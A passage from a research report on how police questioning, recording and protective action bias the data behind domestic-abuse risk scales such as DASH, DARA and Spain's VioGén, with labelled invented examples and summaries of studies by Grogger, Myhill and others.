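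Some officers asked only the questions they thought relevant and entered "no" for the rest. One admitted in an interview that this was almost guessing the victim's answer. Leaving a question out was sometimes sensible. For example, an observer agreed with an officer who did not ask an elderly woman with early dementia about sexual abuse by her son. Skipping questions is riskier in cases between partners, because an officer who wrongly assumes that a quarrel was nothing more serious won't find out without asking.

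Other officers asked, but in a way that suggested the answer. One asked a woman, "He doesn't control you, does he?" Another asked whether the man was short of money instead of asking about financial dependence.

Officers also overruled the answers they got. One woman said her partner always had to get his way or there would be trouble, so she did what he wanted to keep the peace. The officer recorded "no" for control. She also said he had strangled her and, when the officer questioned her further, confirmed that he had gripped and squeezed. The officer recorded "no" for strangulation, but later told colleagues that her partner had grabbed her by the throat. Some officers made the opposite mistake. One recorded "yes" for threats to kill while noting that the victim didn't believe the threats, although the question covers only threats she believed.

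The most deliberate case came from an officer who resented filling in the form for incidents he did not consider domestic abuse. He told an interviewer that he would complete it afterwards from the conversation, without calling the victim back, and try to make it sound low risk to prove his point. If a developer used that form as data, its 27 answers would reflect the officer's opinion of the case.

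Officers can also record answers inaccurately without meaning to. Most of those the researchers watched took notes and typed up the answers later in the shift, and the typed form often didn't match what the researcher remembered the victim saying. The wording of the questions can distort the answers too. One woman answered "no" on stalking because the question refers to "constantly" following or harassing, and her former partner's behaviour wasn't constant. Yet elsewhere in the interview she described at least two episodes, including him waiting outside a male friend's house.

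Better wording seems to help. With DARA, the newer questionnaire, officers ask how often something happens. In pilots in three forces, they recorded controlling behaviour more often with DARA than with DASH. The College of Policing now wants frontline officers to use DARA and leaves DASH, or an alternative, for specialists' later assessments. But police databases still hold old DASH forms, and developers can build tools from them.

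Sometimes officers did not fill in a form. In one case a neighbour reported a man behaving threateningly outside his former partner's house. The officers spent 10 to 15 minutes there and concluded that he had committed no offence. Nobody contacted the woman for an assessment, although force policy required one. A few weeks later she was seriously injured jumping from a first-floor window to escape when he attacked her.

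Missing forms also follow a pattern. *Project Bright Light* (Robinson, Hohl and colleagues, 2025) examined about 115,000 domestic abuse records from Avon and Somerset Police for 2022 to 2024. The DASH assessment was missing in 13.1% of cases between partners or former partners and in 34.1% of the others, which were mostly violence within families. DASH was designed mainly for partners, so officers may reasonably see it as a poor fit for a fight between brothers. If so, their view of the form's purpose affects which cases have data.

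An officer with five years' service made a fairly innocent remark that may be the most important in the fieldwork for a risk scale. He said he knew the questions well enough to pick out the most pertinent ones and ask them in conversation. For a "top-end domestic", he said, he would probably get out the form and fill it in on the spot. So how thoroughly he asked depended on how serious he already thought the case was.

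Officers may form that impression before they arrive. For *Risk Refraction*, Barlow, Walklate and Johnson (2021) held focus groups with 25 officers from a force in southern England and interviewed ten victims. One officer said that if the control room had recorded an assault, you had to judge it as an assault when you got there, even if more was going on. Another described going from job to job and getting the DASH done with no time to think. One victim recalled that the police sometimes graded her case high risk and sometimes medium while the abuse stayed the same, and she wondered whether they hadn't always asked her the right questions.

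### The cluster of answers around control

Officers' thoroughness could also affect research on which questions belong together. Myhill and Hohl (2016), in *The ‘golden thread’*, took a random sample of 600 domestic incidents from a force in the south of England in 2011/12. In 92 of them the officer had submitted a blank DASH form or none, and other exclusions left 488 cases.

Myhill and Hohl fitted a latent trait model, which assumes that one hidden quantity lies behind all the answers and estimates how closely each question follows it. This closeness, called the question's loading, was 0.84 for abuse getting worse, 0.79 for isolation, 0.78 for control and jealousy, and 0.77 for fear, but only 0.24 for injury in the current incident. They concluded that coercive control connects the different parts of a typical case, and that officers who concentrate on injuries will miss it.

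This is a reasonable reading, and it agrees with what they report from studies of domestic killings. The officer effect may also contribute. A patient officer will hear about isolation, control and threats in the same interview, and a hurried one will hear about none of them, but both will notice a black eye. The answers that depend on patience would then vary together, whatever the men were like. The two questions with the lowest loadings, pregnancy and current injury, are also among the three with the lowest ICCs in the later study. But the correlation between loading and ICC across the 26 questions that the two studies share is only about 0.38, so officers' thoroughness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

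Myhill and Hohl acknowledge that they could not tell whether a risk factor was absent or the victim had not disclosed it. The same uncertainty applies to the 2010 Basque revision, which gave more points to items that correlated with the rest of the scale.

### An invented example of unequal questioning

A false danger sign can enter a scale when officers ask about it more often in cases they already consider severe, as happened with jealousy in the made-up scale and as the officer with five years' service seems to have done. Differences between officers are not enough on their own. If some officers ask about jealousy and others don't, but each treats severe and mild cases alike, the forms will understate jealousy in both groups and show no gap between them. The numbers below are invented, except for the group sizes, which come from the original Basque sample. They show that a gap caused by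 selective questioning can pass the chi-squared test that the EPV's designers used.

Suppose a trait is present in 30% of both severe and non-severe cases, so it is unrelated to severity. Officers ask about it in 90% of the severe cases and 50% of the others, and they enter "no" if they haven't asked.

| | Severe cases | Non-severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 269 | 812 |
| Trait actually present | 81 (30%) | 244 (30%) |
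| Officers ask about it | 90% | 50% |
| Recorded as present | 73 (27%) | 122 (15%) |

Every "yes" on these forms is true, but the trait now looks almost twice as common among severe cases. The odds of a "yes" are 73 to 196 in the severe group and 122 to 690 in the other group, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.1. The chi-squared value is about 20, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. A developer would therefore have good statistical grounds for including the item, even though it has no predictive value.

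The difference in questioning does not have to be that large. If officers asked in 90% of severe cases and 70% of the others, the recorded rates would be 27% and 21%, with a chi-squared value of about 4.2, which still passes the test. A larger sample would make this problem worse, because the test would detect even smaller differences in questioning.

A study like that of Myhill and colleagues might not detect the problem either. If every officer asked in 90% of severe cases and 50% of the others, and they all had a similar mix of cases, the officers would not differ from one another, so the ICC would be about zero. The officer effect that Myhill and colleagues measured and the unequal questioning in the example are separate problems, although the same habit of skipping questions can produce both.

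How realistic the example is depends on how often officers ask each question in severe and in milder cases, which none of these studies measured. In Avon and Somerset, officers completed the form in about 87% of partner cases and 66% of the others, so gaps of this size can occur between types of case. But a missing form is not the same as a false "no", and these cases were grouped by relationship, not severity.

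Survey interviewers skip questions too. In the survey that Sturgis and colleagues studied, 17% of the timings were between one and three seconds, too short to ask a question and hear the answer. Recordings showed that interviewers had mostly not read those questions out. They were trained interviewers on a well-run survey, working in calmer conditions than police officers called to a home after a fight.

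In the Basque data, unlike in the example, a question left blank did not count as a "no", because the designers threw out incomplete forms for the 2010 revision. This protects against the error only if officers left blank the questions they had not asked. On DASH, some officers filled in "no" for those questions instead, which made the form look complete.

The scale can also lose a real danger sign if officers rarely ask about it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sexual coercion is present in 30% of severe cases and 15% of the others. If officers always asked about it, the chi-squared value would be about 30. If they asked in only one case in ten, equally often in both groups, they would record it in 8 of the 269 severe cases and 12 of the other 812. The value would then be about 2.5, and the question would fail the test.

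Myhill and colleagues warn that machine-learning models trained on DASH answers and crime records risk creating a feedback loop, because officers under-record coercive control and the models will then struggle to predict harm that involves little physical violence. Their data support the claim about under-recording, but they did not examine a model trained on those records or a retrained scale. They also did not test how well officers judge the overall danger. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) did, and found that officers' predictions were poor.

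## What officers believe about risk and how accurate they are

Officers' beliefs make a scale worse only where the beliefs are wrong. Researchers can check whether they are wrong by comparing officers' risk ratings with what later happened to the victims, as Grogger and colleagues did for English officers' DASH ratings. *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) is a set of slides on an earlier version of that work, so its numbers may differ somewhat from the final ones.

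The data come from Greater Manchester Police, which serves about three million people. Grogger used about 154,000 domestic abuse incidents from 2014 to 2019 between men and women in relationships. For each incident, the force had the DASH answers, the officer's rating, and records of both people's earlier abuse and crimes. The outcome was whether the police received another domestic abuse call involving serious violence or a sexual offence within 12 months.

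Officers did little better than chance at predicting serious violence, with an AUC of 0.515. They had rated 88.8% of the cases that led to a later call about serious violence below high risk. The AUC of a rating with only two values is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so officers must have given a high-risk rating to about 11% of the cases where serious violence followed and about 8% of the cases where it didn't. The Centre for Economic Performance (CEP) at the London School of Economics reports that one set of 16,203 cases included 1,917 repeat attacks, and that police had not identified the man as high risk in 1,702 of them.

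Protection may have prevented some attacks that officers had correctly predicted, so Grogger and colleagues estimated what would have happened without it. Accuracy was still low, and in some cases worse than chance. The 2024 slides give accuracy for each officer who had handled at least 100 cases. An officer with 100 cases would see about 12 repeat attacks, so one or two ratings can make an ordinary officer look very good or very bad, and some of the worst results are probably due to bad luck.

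### Comparing ratings and outcomes question by question

Low accuracy does not show which beliefs are wrong. To find out, Grogger estimated how each DASH answer relates to the officer's rating, and then how the same answer relates to later violence:

Dᵢ = Qᵢα + Zᵢφ + εᵢ

Y*ᵢ = Qᵢβ + Zᵢψ + uᵢ

Dᵢ is 1 if the officer rated case i high risk and 0 otherwise. Y*ᵢ is 1 if serious violence followed, or if it would have followed without protection according to the estimate. Qᵢ contains the DASH answers, with 1 for each "yes", and Zᵢ contains information from police records. εᵢ and uᵢ stand for everything the equations leave out. With the other answers and the records unchanged, a "yes" to a question raises the chance of a high-risk rating by that question's α and the chance of later serious violence by its β. If α is larger than β, officers seem to give the answer too much weight.

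In a made-up example, officers rate 20% of cases with a threat to kill as high risk, but only 5% of other cases. Serious violence follows in 15% of the cases with a threat and 11.5% of the others. If no other factors matter, α is 0.15, β is 0.035, and the gap between them is 0.115.

Grogger found that gap for threats to kill, and gaps of 0.092 for threats to the children and 0.084 for an injury in the current incident. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The standard error, which measures how much chance typically shifts an estimate, was 0.012 or less for each. Grogger calls this pattern overreaction, meaning that officers' ratings respond to a feature more strongly than the later violence justifies. These three gaps were the largest, and Grogger suggests that such features come to mind easily because they show that a man wants to hurt someone or is able to, and police officers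 promise to prevent that harm.

The two equations also resemble two ways of building a risk scale. A scale built to reproduce officers' ratings would have weights close to α, and one built to predict later violence would have weights close to β. The gap between α and β therefore shows roughly how much of the officers' error the first scale would copy.

Almost all the α values were positive, as expected if officers took every "yes" as a bad sign. But 13 of the β values were negative, meaning that a "yes" to those questions went with less later violence. Some may be negative by chance, or because the questions overlap too much for the regression to separate them. Grogger attributes the mismatch to either the questionnaire's design or officers' lack of opportunity to learn. If officers base their idea of danger partly on the form, its designers' mistakes can affect later records through officers'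 ratings.

### Rare features and common ones

Officers make the opposite mistake with alcohol and drug problems, which were present in nearly 40% of incidents and predicted later violence but did not raise officers' ratings. CEP reports that a man's use of alcohol made the police more likely to charge him but less likely to grade the case as high risk. Officers may think a charge has dealt with the problem, or they may see drunken violence as a one-off.

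Grogger explains this with representativeness bias, an idea from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A feature is representative of a group if it is more common in that group than outside it. People who judge by representativeness picture a typical member of the group and give these features too much weight. A later refinement of the theory predicts that rare features will distort judgement a lot and common ones very little.

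Here is an example with invented numbers. Out of 1,000 women who call the police, 100 are later seriously attacked.

| Feature of the case | Among the 100 later attacked | Among the other 900 | Chance of attack with the feature | Chance of attack without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangulation | 12 | 72 | 14.3% | 9.6% |
| Partner has alcohol or drug problem | 50 | 342 | 12.8% | 8.2% |

Strangulation raises the chance of an attack by 4.7 percentage points and an alcohol or drug problem raises it by 4.5, so an accurate officer would give them about equal weight. But strangulation is unusual and makes a case stand out, while officers see drunk men every weekend. An officer who expects the next victim to be a woman who has been strangled will miss 88 of the 100 women who are later attacked.

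The Manchester ratings fit this pattern. Grogger identified nine features, including strangulation, weapons, isolation and injury, that were rare (present in under 17% of cases) but more common where serious violence followed. All nine raised officers' ratings. Two common features (present in over 37% of cases), alcohol or drug problems and past trouble with the police, also went with later violence but did not affect the ratings. Two common features are a limited test of the theory. Threats to kill and threats to children are in neither group, so representativeness doesn't explain the two largest gaps.

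### What a gap can and cannot prove

A gap between α and β can exist even when an officer's beliefs are accurate, because a rating is a decision and not a probability. Suppose an officer knows that the chance of serious violence is 10% without a threat to kill and 20% with one, and rates every case above 15% as high risk. The threat raises the chance of a high-risk rating from 0 to 100%, so α is 1, while β is 0.1. This is less of a problem when comparing questions with each other, because if alcohol problems and strangulation predict violence about equally well, accurate officers should not respond to one and ignore the other.

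Officers were also judging something slightly different from what the researchers measured. High risk on DASH means that serious harm could happen at any time. An officer who takes a death threat seriously may be thinking of a killing, which is far too rare to have much effect on a count of violent calls over 12 months. Giving extra weight to such a threat could be sensible even if most of the men who make one don't attack again within a year.

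If officers question victims more thoroughly in cases they already think are serious, as the fieldwork in other English forces suggests, α will also be too large. One of Grogger's checks compares only cases that the same officer handled. This removes differences between officers, but it doesn't correct the bias if each officer fills in the form differently for serious and mild cases.

Grogger and colleagues offer several other kinds of evidence that the ratings were mistakes, but asking people what they believe is more direct. For *Prediction Errors, Incarceration, and Violent Crime*, researchers asked American prosecutors how often defendants of different ages and criminal histories are arrested again for violence. They underestimated how much rearrest falls with age and overestimated how much it rises with criminal history. A similar survey of officers who handle domestic abuse would separate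 their beliefs about risk from the level of risk at which they choose to act.

### What better officers know

Police can reply that officers have some real information that a questionnaire misses. An officer might notice that a woman looks at her partner before she answers, or remember an earlier visit to the same address. Grogger and colleagues found some support for this among the more skilled officers, who used information that the questionnaire did not capture to improve their predictions. Less skilled officers also used such information, but in ways that made their predictions worse.

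The 2024 slides contain another hint that the extra concerns officers wrote down had, on average, some predictive value. A "yes" to DASH's final question, about any other relevant information, was one of the nine rare features that were more common in cases where serious violence followed.

This complicates the argument that police records merely pass on prejudice. A scale built from officers' ratings includes what good officers notice, which a scale built only from the fixed questions leaves out, but it also includes the errors of worse officers. The developer can't easily separate the two when each officer has seen only a dozen or so repeat attacks. Grogger lists the same advantages and disadvantages of human judgement, but thinks the evidence clearly favours statistical predictions, which did better on the same force's data.

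Officers might predict risk more accurately if they learned how their predictions turned out. Grogger quotes a 2016 study of three forces in which very few officers could recall any training specifically on risk assessment, and supervision and feedback were largely absent. An officer who rates a case as standard risk may never hear about the next attack if a colleague takes the call, so a wrong belief can last for years.

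### Where the beliefs come from

Officers could form wrong beliefs through prejudice or by learning honestly from incomplete records. González, De Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, tested the second possibility with senior officers in Colombia. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and some numbers may change. They studied selection neglect, which means treating the cases one sees as a fair sample of all cases. Only about 31% of crimes in Colombia are reported to the police, and the share is 43% in Bogotá but 22% in rural areas. An officer who compares the number of reports in two places without allowing for this difference will tend to overestimate crime where people report a larger share of it.

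In September 2025 the researchers invited all 202 police captains training in Bogotá for promotion to major. Eighteen declined, two did not finish, and 182 completed the experiment. They had 14 years of service on average, and a quarter had just been running a police station.

The captains repeatedly saw two fictitious neighbourhoods and had to say which had more crime. For each one, they were given the number of reported crimes and the reporting rate, the chance that a crime gets reported. An earlier draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025), has a simple example. Neighbourhood A has 120 reports and a reporting rate of 75%, while B has 100 reports and a rate of 50%. Dividing the reports by the rate gives 160 crimes in A and 200 in B, so B is the right answer even though A has more reports.

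The researchers deliberately made the task easy. They explained how reporting worked, checked that the captains understood, and set the reports so that the division always gave the right answer. Each captain had a minute per choice and an on-screen calculator, and could win $5 if a randomly chosen answer was correct.

The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time, worse than chance, when they had to correct for the reporting rate. They also made mistakes when the choice was not close. Near the end of the first part, the captains could pick one extra piece of information to see alongside the reports, and 36% did not pick the reporting rate. In the earlier draft, 30% of captains never corrected for the reporting rate, 20% always did, and the rest sometimes did.

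The captains did not correct for data that over-represented one group either. Some saw two cities that had the same average amount of crime, but one had a reporting rate about 30 percentage points higher. They chose the city with more reporting about 60% of the time, while captains who saw cities with equal average reporting rates split their choices about evenly. The cities were identified only by letters, so the captains could not have held any prejudice against their residents.

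The researchers also built a feedback loop into part of the experiment. If a captain predicted more crime in one city, that city's reporting rate went up by 15 points in the next round. These captains repeated their previous choice about 68% of the time, compared with 53% for captains without the loop. With both the loop and unequal reporting from the start, 37% of captains chose the same city six times in a row, compared with about 6% with neither. Most of the captains in this part also had advice from an algorithm. For the 55 who did not, the loop's effect on choosing the same city every time was about as large but not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.065).

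These results are evidence that experienced officers can keep a loop going without any prejudice, but they don't show that such a loop exists in police work, because the researchers programmed how each prediction affected the next round's data. The captains were also judging places, not violent men, but the same mistake could easily happen with partner violence. An officer who reads old files would have to correct for how often colleagues asked about jealousy in severe and in milder cases, and the files don't record that. Most of the Colombian captains failed to correct consistently even when the rate they needed was on the screen.

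The third of captains who were most sceptical of crime reports in their own work showed little or no selection neglect, while accuracy among the third who trusted the reports most fell by 49 percentage points when they had to make the correction. Captains who used the calculator also did much better, although they may have already understood the problem. Captains who had recently planned patrols were about 20 percentage points more likely than administrative staff to ask for the reporting rate, but they were not clearly better at using it.

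The researchers gave some captains recommendations from an algorithm that corrected for reporting and told them about the correction. Captains who had mostly neglected reporting earlier rejected this advice in about 68% of the cases where the correction mattered. Similar captains rejected advice based on raw reports only about a fifth of the time. These captains were more likely to accept recommendations that matched how they read the data, so an officer with a wrong belief may also resist a scale that would correct it.

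## How police action decides which outcomes are recorded

Grogger and colleagues judged the Manchester officers against later calls to the same police force, and DARAT's developers used later police records as labels. These records depend on whether anyone calls the police, what officers write down, and what the police did in the meantime to stop the violence.

### From an attack to a label

A repeat attack enters the data only if the man attacks again, somebody tells the police, the police record a crime, and they class it as the type of offence the developer counts. The chance of a recorded repeat is therefore a product:

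P(recorded repeat) = P(attack) × P(report | attack) × P(crime record | report) × P(counted type | crime record)

The bar means "given", so P(report | attack) is the share of attacks that somebody reports. Two men can be equally dangerous and still differ in the other three factors.

Reporting depends heavily on the offence. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites the US national victim survey, in which 61% of aggravated assaults, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults were reported to the police. Reports are also more likely when there is a weapon, an injury or a third person present. Police records are therefore much more likely to include a fight that neighbours overhear than sexual coercion in private.

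The recorded rate of repeat abuse also depends on how a repeat is defined. *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023) used the Manchester data and counted violence with injury or a sexual offence between the same two people within a year. A graze or a black eye is enough, but a punch that leaves no mark is not. An injury the woman causes to the man also counts, but his attack on a later partner does not. On this definition, 13% of incidents led to a repeat. *Deterrence or Backlash?* (Amaral, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) counted any further emergency call about domestic violence at the same address in the West Midlands, and found one within a year in 49% of cases. The two forces may differ somewhat, but most of that gap must come from the definitions.

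Suppose 1,000 women are isolated from family and friends and 1,000 are not, and 30% of each group are attacked once more. Only reporting differs, because the isolated women have fewer people around them who might call the police.

| | Isolated women | Other women |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked again | 300 | 300 |
| Somebody reports it | 120 (40%) | 180 (60%) |
| Police record a crime | 108 (90%) | 162 (90%) |
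| Police class it as violence with injury | 72 (two-thirds) | 108 (two-thirds) |

The records show a repeat rate of 7.2% for isolated women and 10.8% for the others. The chi-squared value is about 7.9, so a developer would have good statistical grounds for treating isolation as a sign of safety. The same difference would appear if both groups reported equally often but officers recorded the isolated women's reports as crimes a third less often.

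In the real Manchester data, isolation was more common in cases where the police later recorded serious violence. If isolated women report less, the underreporting was too small to reverse this pattern, and isolation is a stronger danger sign than it appears in the records.

### Arrests and reports as measures of offending

Many American risk tools predict whether the police will arrest someone again, so an offence counts only if it leads to an arrest. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, estimated that about half of violent offences became known to the police and about one in five led to an arrest. They used the victim survey to estimate how likely each kind of offence is to be reported, then weighted the police records accordingly, so that a recorded offence with a 25% chance of being reported counts as four offences.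 The method assumes that similar offences have the same chance of being reported in the survey and in the police data, and that the police record every offence they hear about. The second assumption is doubtful for partner violence.

Arrest rates also vary a lot among offences the police know about. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied about 3.5 million violent incidents from 16 US states. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. Much of the difference comes from where the incidents happened. For simple assault, the arrest rate was 26% in Memphis and 54% in the Nashville area. Within each area the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but a much larger share of offenders in Memphis were Black. A tool that learned from these arrests would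 rate a man in Nashville as about twice as risky as a man in Memphis who behaved the same way. Some of the variation between places may exist only in the data, because some agencies may not submit cases that end without an arrest.

For drug offences and drunk driving, the difference between the races is reversed. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much this affects four existing risk tools. Using arrest records from Harris County, Texas, they estimated each group's total offences by dividing its arrests by the share of its offences that lead to arrest, so 10 arrests at a rate of 5% imply 200 offences. They then distributed the offences that had not led to arrest at random within the group, with more going to people who had more arrests. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than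 White people of the same age and sex with similar arrest records. When they matched people on estimated offences instead, the gap was 4.5 to 11 points.

The second set of figures is less certain. The arrest rates came from national surveys, not from Harris County, and nobody knows who committed the missing offences. Assigning those offences at random also makes the matching looser, which could widen the gap by itself, although the gap changed fairly little when the researchers tied the offences more closely to past arrests. Still, it seems right that if a tool's inputs and its test both come from arrests, the test will miss errors that they share.

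Victims' reports avoid some of these problems because officers do not generate them, but they are biased too, because victims in some districts report less often than in others. In a simulation based on Bogotá, Akpinar and colleagues found that unequal reporting alone moved predicted crime hot spots away from high-crime districts where few victims reported.

None of these studies tested a partner-violence scale, but they show that the errors can go in either direction. A developer therefore can't correct for them by assuming that the police always record too much about disadvantaged groups.

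### How a high-risk grade changes the record

So far this report has treated the police only as recorders of outcomes. They also act on high-risk grades, and their actions can distort the outcome label in two opposite ways.

Officers who watch a man more closely find more offences. Suppose courts have ordered 100 men rated high-risk and 100 rated lower-risk to stay away from their former partners, and 40 in each group break the order. Officers visit the former partners of the high-risk men every week and learn that 30 of the men broke the order. They learn of only 10 in the other group. In the records, the high-risk men look three times as likely to break an order, although both groups did so at the same rate.

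Successful protection has the opposite effect, because it prevents the violence that would have confirmed the rating. In this invented example, officers correctly identify 100 women who are in much more danger than the other 900.

| | Rated high risk | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 100 | 900 |
| Attacked if nobody had protected them | 30 (30%) | 90 (10%) |
| Actually attacked | 10 (10%) | 90 (10%) |

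Protection saved 20 women, and each of them is recorded as a false alarm. The officers' ratings would have had an AUC of about 0.59 without protection, but on the recorded outcomes their AUC is exactly 0.5, which makes them look no better than guessing. A developer who used these records would also conclude that whatever worried the officers about the 100 women did not raise the women's risk.

Which distortion is larger probably depends on the outcome. Police mostly learn of broken orders by checking or by staying in touch with the victim, so closer watching should distort those records more than prevention does. They learn of nearly all killings however closely they were watching, so prevention should be the main distortion there.

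Child protection offers good evidence that acting on a score can change the later record. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, in the United States. When supervisors saw an algorithm's risk score, children at the highest predicted risk got more services and foster placements, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. A researcher who checked the score only against those later reports would underrate it.

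### Estimating what would have happened without protection

In the purest form of the selective labels problem, the outcome is missing. For example, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have offended if released. When police protect someone, there is still an outcome, but the protection may have changed it.

Let D be 1 if the police protected the woman and 0 if they didn't. Let Y(1) be 1 if she would be attacked with protection, and Y(0) be 1 if she would be attacked without it. The records contain

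Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0)

To know how dangerous a man is, a developer needs to know what would happen without protection, Y(0), in every case, but the records contain this outcome only for women who were not protected.

Grogger fills the gap with a causal forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts cases into groups with similar features, and the forest uses these groups to find comparable cases with and without protection. The result is an estimate of the effect of protection, τ(x), for a case with features x. In its simplest form, the corrected outcome is then

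Y* = Y − D × τ(x)

If protection lowers the chance of an attack by 20 percentage points in a certain kind of case, τ(x) is −0.2. A protected woman with no recorded attack then counts as 0.2 of an attack instead of zero.

This method works only if the police protected some women and not others with similar features. It also requires conditional independence, which means that among cases that look the same in the data, the police's choice of whom to protect is effectively random. If an officer gave a high-risk grade because of something that isn't in the file, the woman was probably in more danger than the women she is compared with. The estimate would then understate the effect of protection, and the officer's rating would look less accurate than it was.

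This is hard to reconcile with Grogger and colleagues' finding that the more skilled officers use information the questionnaire doesn't capture, unless the police's other records contain most of that information. Grogger replies that any remaining differences may even out if officers act on hunches and hazy memories of earlier cases. That is plausible for officers whose predictions are barely better than chance, but it assumes much of what the test is meant to establish. After the correction, officers had more true positives and fewer false positives, as expected, but they still predicted poorly.

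### Charges and high-risk grades in Manchester

How much the correction matters depends on how much violence the police prevent. Black and colleagues used 154,102 incidents to estimate the preventive effect of criminal charges and of the high-risk grade. For charges, they first estimated each incident's probability p of a charge from about 80 features, including the couple's history, the number of "yes" answers on the DASH form and the officer's past habits. They then gave each uncharged incident a weight of p / (1 − p), so that the uncharged group resembled the charged one. An uncharged incident with a 50% chance of a charge gets a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance gets about 0.11. They did the same for the high-risk grade. This method also relies on conditional independence.

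| | Charge | High-risk grade |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with it | 17,965 | 13,829 |
| Violent repeat recorded, with it | 11.3% | 16.5% |
| Violent repeat recorded, without it | 13.2% | 12.6% |
| Simple difference (percentage points) | −2.0 | +3.8 |
| Estimated effect (percentage points) | −4.9 to −5.9 | −0.3 to −0.6 |

Charges cut recorded violent repeats by about 5 percentage points, or almost 40% of the overall rate of 13%. The high-risk grade had no detectable effect. Black and colleagues had no data on which services each woman received, so some services may work even if the average package does not.

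If these estimates are right, successful protection explains few of the high-risk grades that look like false alarms. In one version of the estimate, protection could have cut repeat violence by at most about 2 percentage points, given the margin of error. That is fewer than 300 prevented repeats, compared with 11,552 high-risk cases with no recorded repeat. The officers' predictions were therefore mostly as poor as they look, at least as measured by recorded violence.

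Charges distort the label much more. A 5-point reduction among the 17,965 charged cases means that charges prevented about 900 violent repeats. The police recorded 2,023, so the records leave out nearly a third of the violent repeats that would have followed if the police had not charged these men. Features that lead to charges will look less dangerous than they are. Alcohol is probably one of them, since it made a charge more likely in Manchester.

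Black and colleagues' comparison is weakest where officers could see danger that the data do not record. Amaral and colleagues show how large the resulting error can be. In their plain regression on West Midlands data, arrest appeared to have no effect on later calls. But dispatchers there send whichever team is available, and some teams arrest far more readily than others. By comparing similar calls that happened to get stricter or more lenient teams, the researchers estimated that an arrest cut the chance of another call within a year from 96% to about 47%. This estimate applies only to the roughly 4% of cases in which the choice of team decided whether the man was arrested, and these tended to be repeat offenders. The plain regression also adjusted only for the urgency, time and place of the call. Black and colleagues adjusted for far more, so their error is probably smaller, but it could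 still hide some benefit from the high-risk grade.

The other difficulty is that both studies count only reported violence. Black and colleagues checked whether charges had merely made victims afraid to call by splitting the incidents by who had reported them. Charges had a slightly larger effect where someone other than the victim had called. This test is fairly indirect, because they split the original incidents and not the repeats. Amaral and colleagues looked at the repeat calls themselves. After an arrest, serious repeat calls fell sharply, minor ones rose slightly, and calls from third parties fell more than calls from victims. If arrest had made women afraid to call, the opposite should have happened. The small rise in minor calls suggests that some women became more willing to call.

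Support for high-risk victims could also make them more likely to report attacks. Black and colleagues found that a high-risk grade without a charge was associated with 1.6 points more recorded violence. These women may have been in more danger than the data showed, or they may have trusted the police more and so reported more. Suppose that without support, 24 of 100 high-risk women would be attacked and half of them would report it, giving 12 recorded attacks. If 18 were attacked with support and two-thirds reported it, there would again be 12 recorded attacks. Support would appear to have no effect even though it had prevented a quarter of the attacks.

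## How a score shapes the records that follow: Spain's VioGén system

Police forces use VioGén everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The Interior Ministry has revised it several times, partly using data from cases that earlier versions had already scored. Those scores influenced how often the police contacted each woman and how much protection she got, so they may have changed the records that the ministry used for the next version.

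### From a report to the case file

When a woman reports her partner, an officer opens a case and fills in a form called the VPR, which estimates the risk of new violence. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol in force since June 2025, allows only officers to fill in the form and requires them to finish it before the woman leaves the police station. They should check what she says against other sources, such as witnesses, documents and the man himself. They can enter "not known", but should do so as rarely as possible. They can fill in the form again as often as they need to until they send the file to the court.

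The system then computes a risk level and prompts the officer to agree or disagree. An officer who disagrees can choose another level and give reasons, which should help to improve the system, according to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (2018), the ministry's book on VioGén by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas. Officers can raise the level but not lower it, as with the Basque EPV-R, according to *Auditoría Externa de VioGén*, a 2022 outside audit by Eticas.

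At the lowest risk level, officers check on the woman occasionally, and at the highest they may guard her house or track the man's movements. They then reassess the case with a second form, the VPER. González Álvarez and colleagues give the deadlines as 72 hours for extreme risk, seven days for high, 30 days for medium and 60 days for low. Over 180 days at the same level, a low-risk woman would have three scheduled reassessments and a high-risk woman about 25. Officers must also complete a new form straight away after a new violent incident.

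Most of these steps produce data that developers can use later. The officer's answers supply the items, and a new incident supplies the label. The ministry's researchers planned to refine the weights using records of men who attacked again, as those records accumulated. But the risk level can affect whether the police record a new incident, because frequent contact helps officers discover violence and protection prevents some of it.

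The level can also affect the answers on later forms, because the police send it to the court. AlgorithmWatch describes the case of Itziar P., a psychologist in Castellón who reported her husband's threats in February 2018 and was assessed as low risk. A judge refused her request to stop him from seeing their two daughters, partly because of the low rating. Seven months later he killed both girls while they were staying with him.

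VioGén now estimates the risk of a killing partly from whether the man has broken a court order before. A man can only break an order that a judge has issued, so if a low rating leads a judge to deny one, this item may stay unmarked on the next form.

### What each revision used

The first VPR, in 2007, had 20 questions. The ministry updated it five times by 2010, but González Álvarez and colleagues do not say how many cases these updates used. A larger revision began in 2014. From August 2015 to April 2016, the ministry collected 6,613 cases with draft versions of the new forms, while officers kept using the old ones in their ordinary work. So the old score presumably mostly determined how much protection a woman got while the ministry waited to see whether the man would attack her again.

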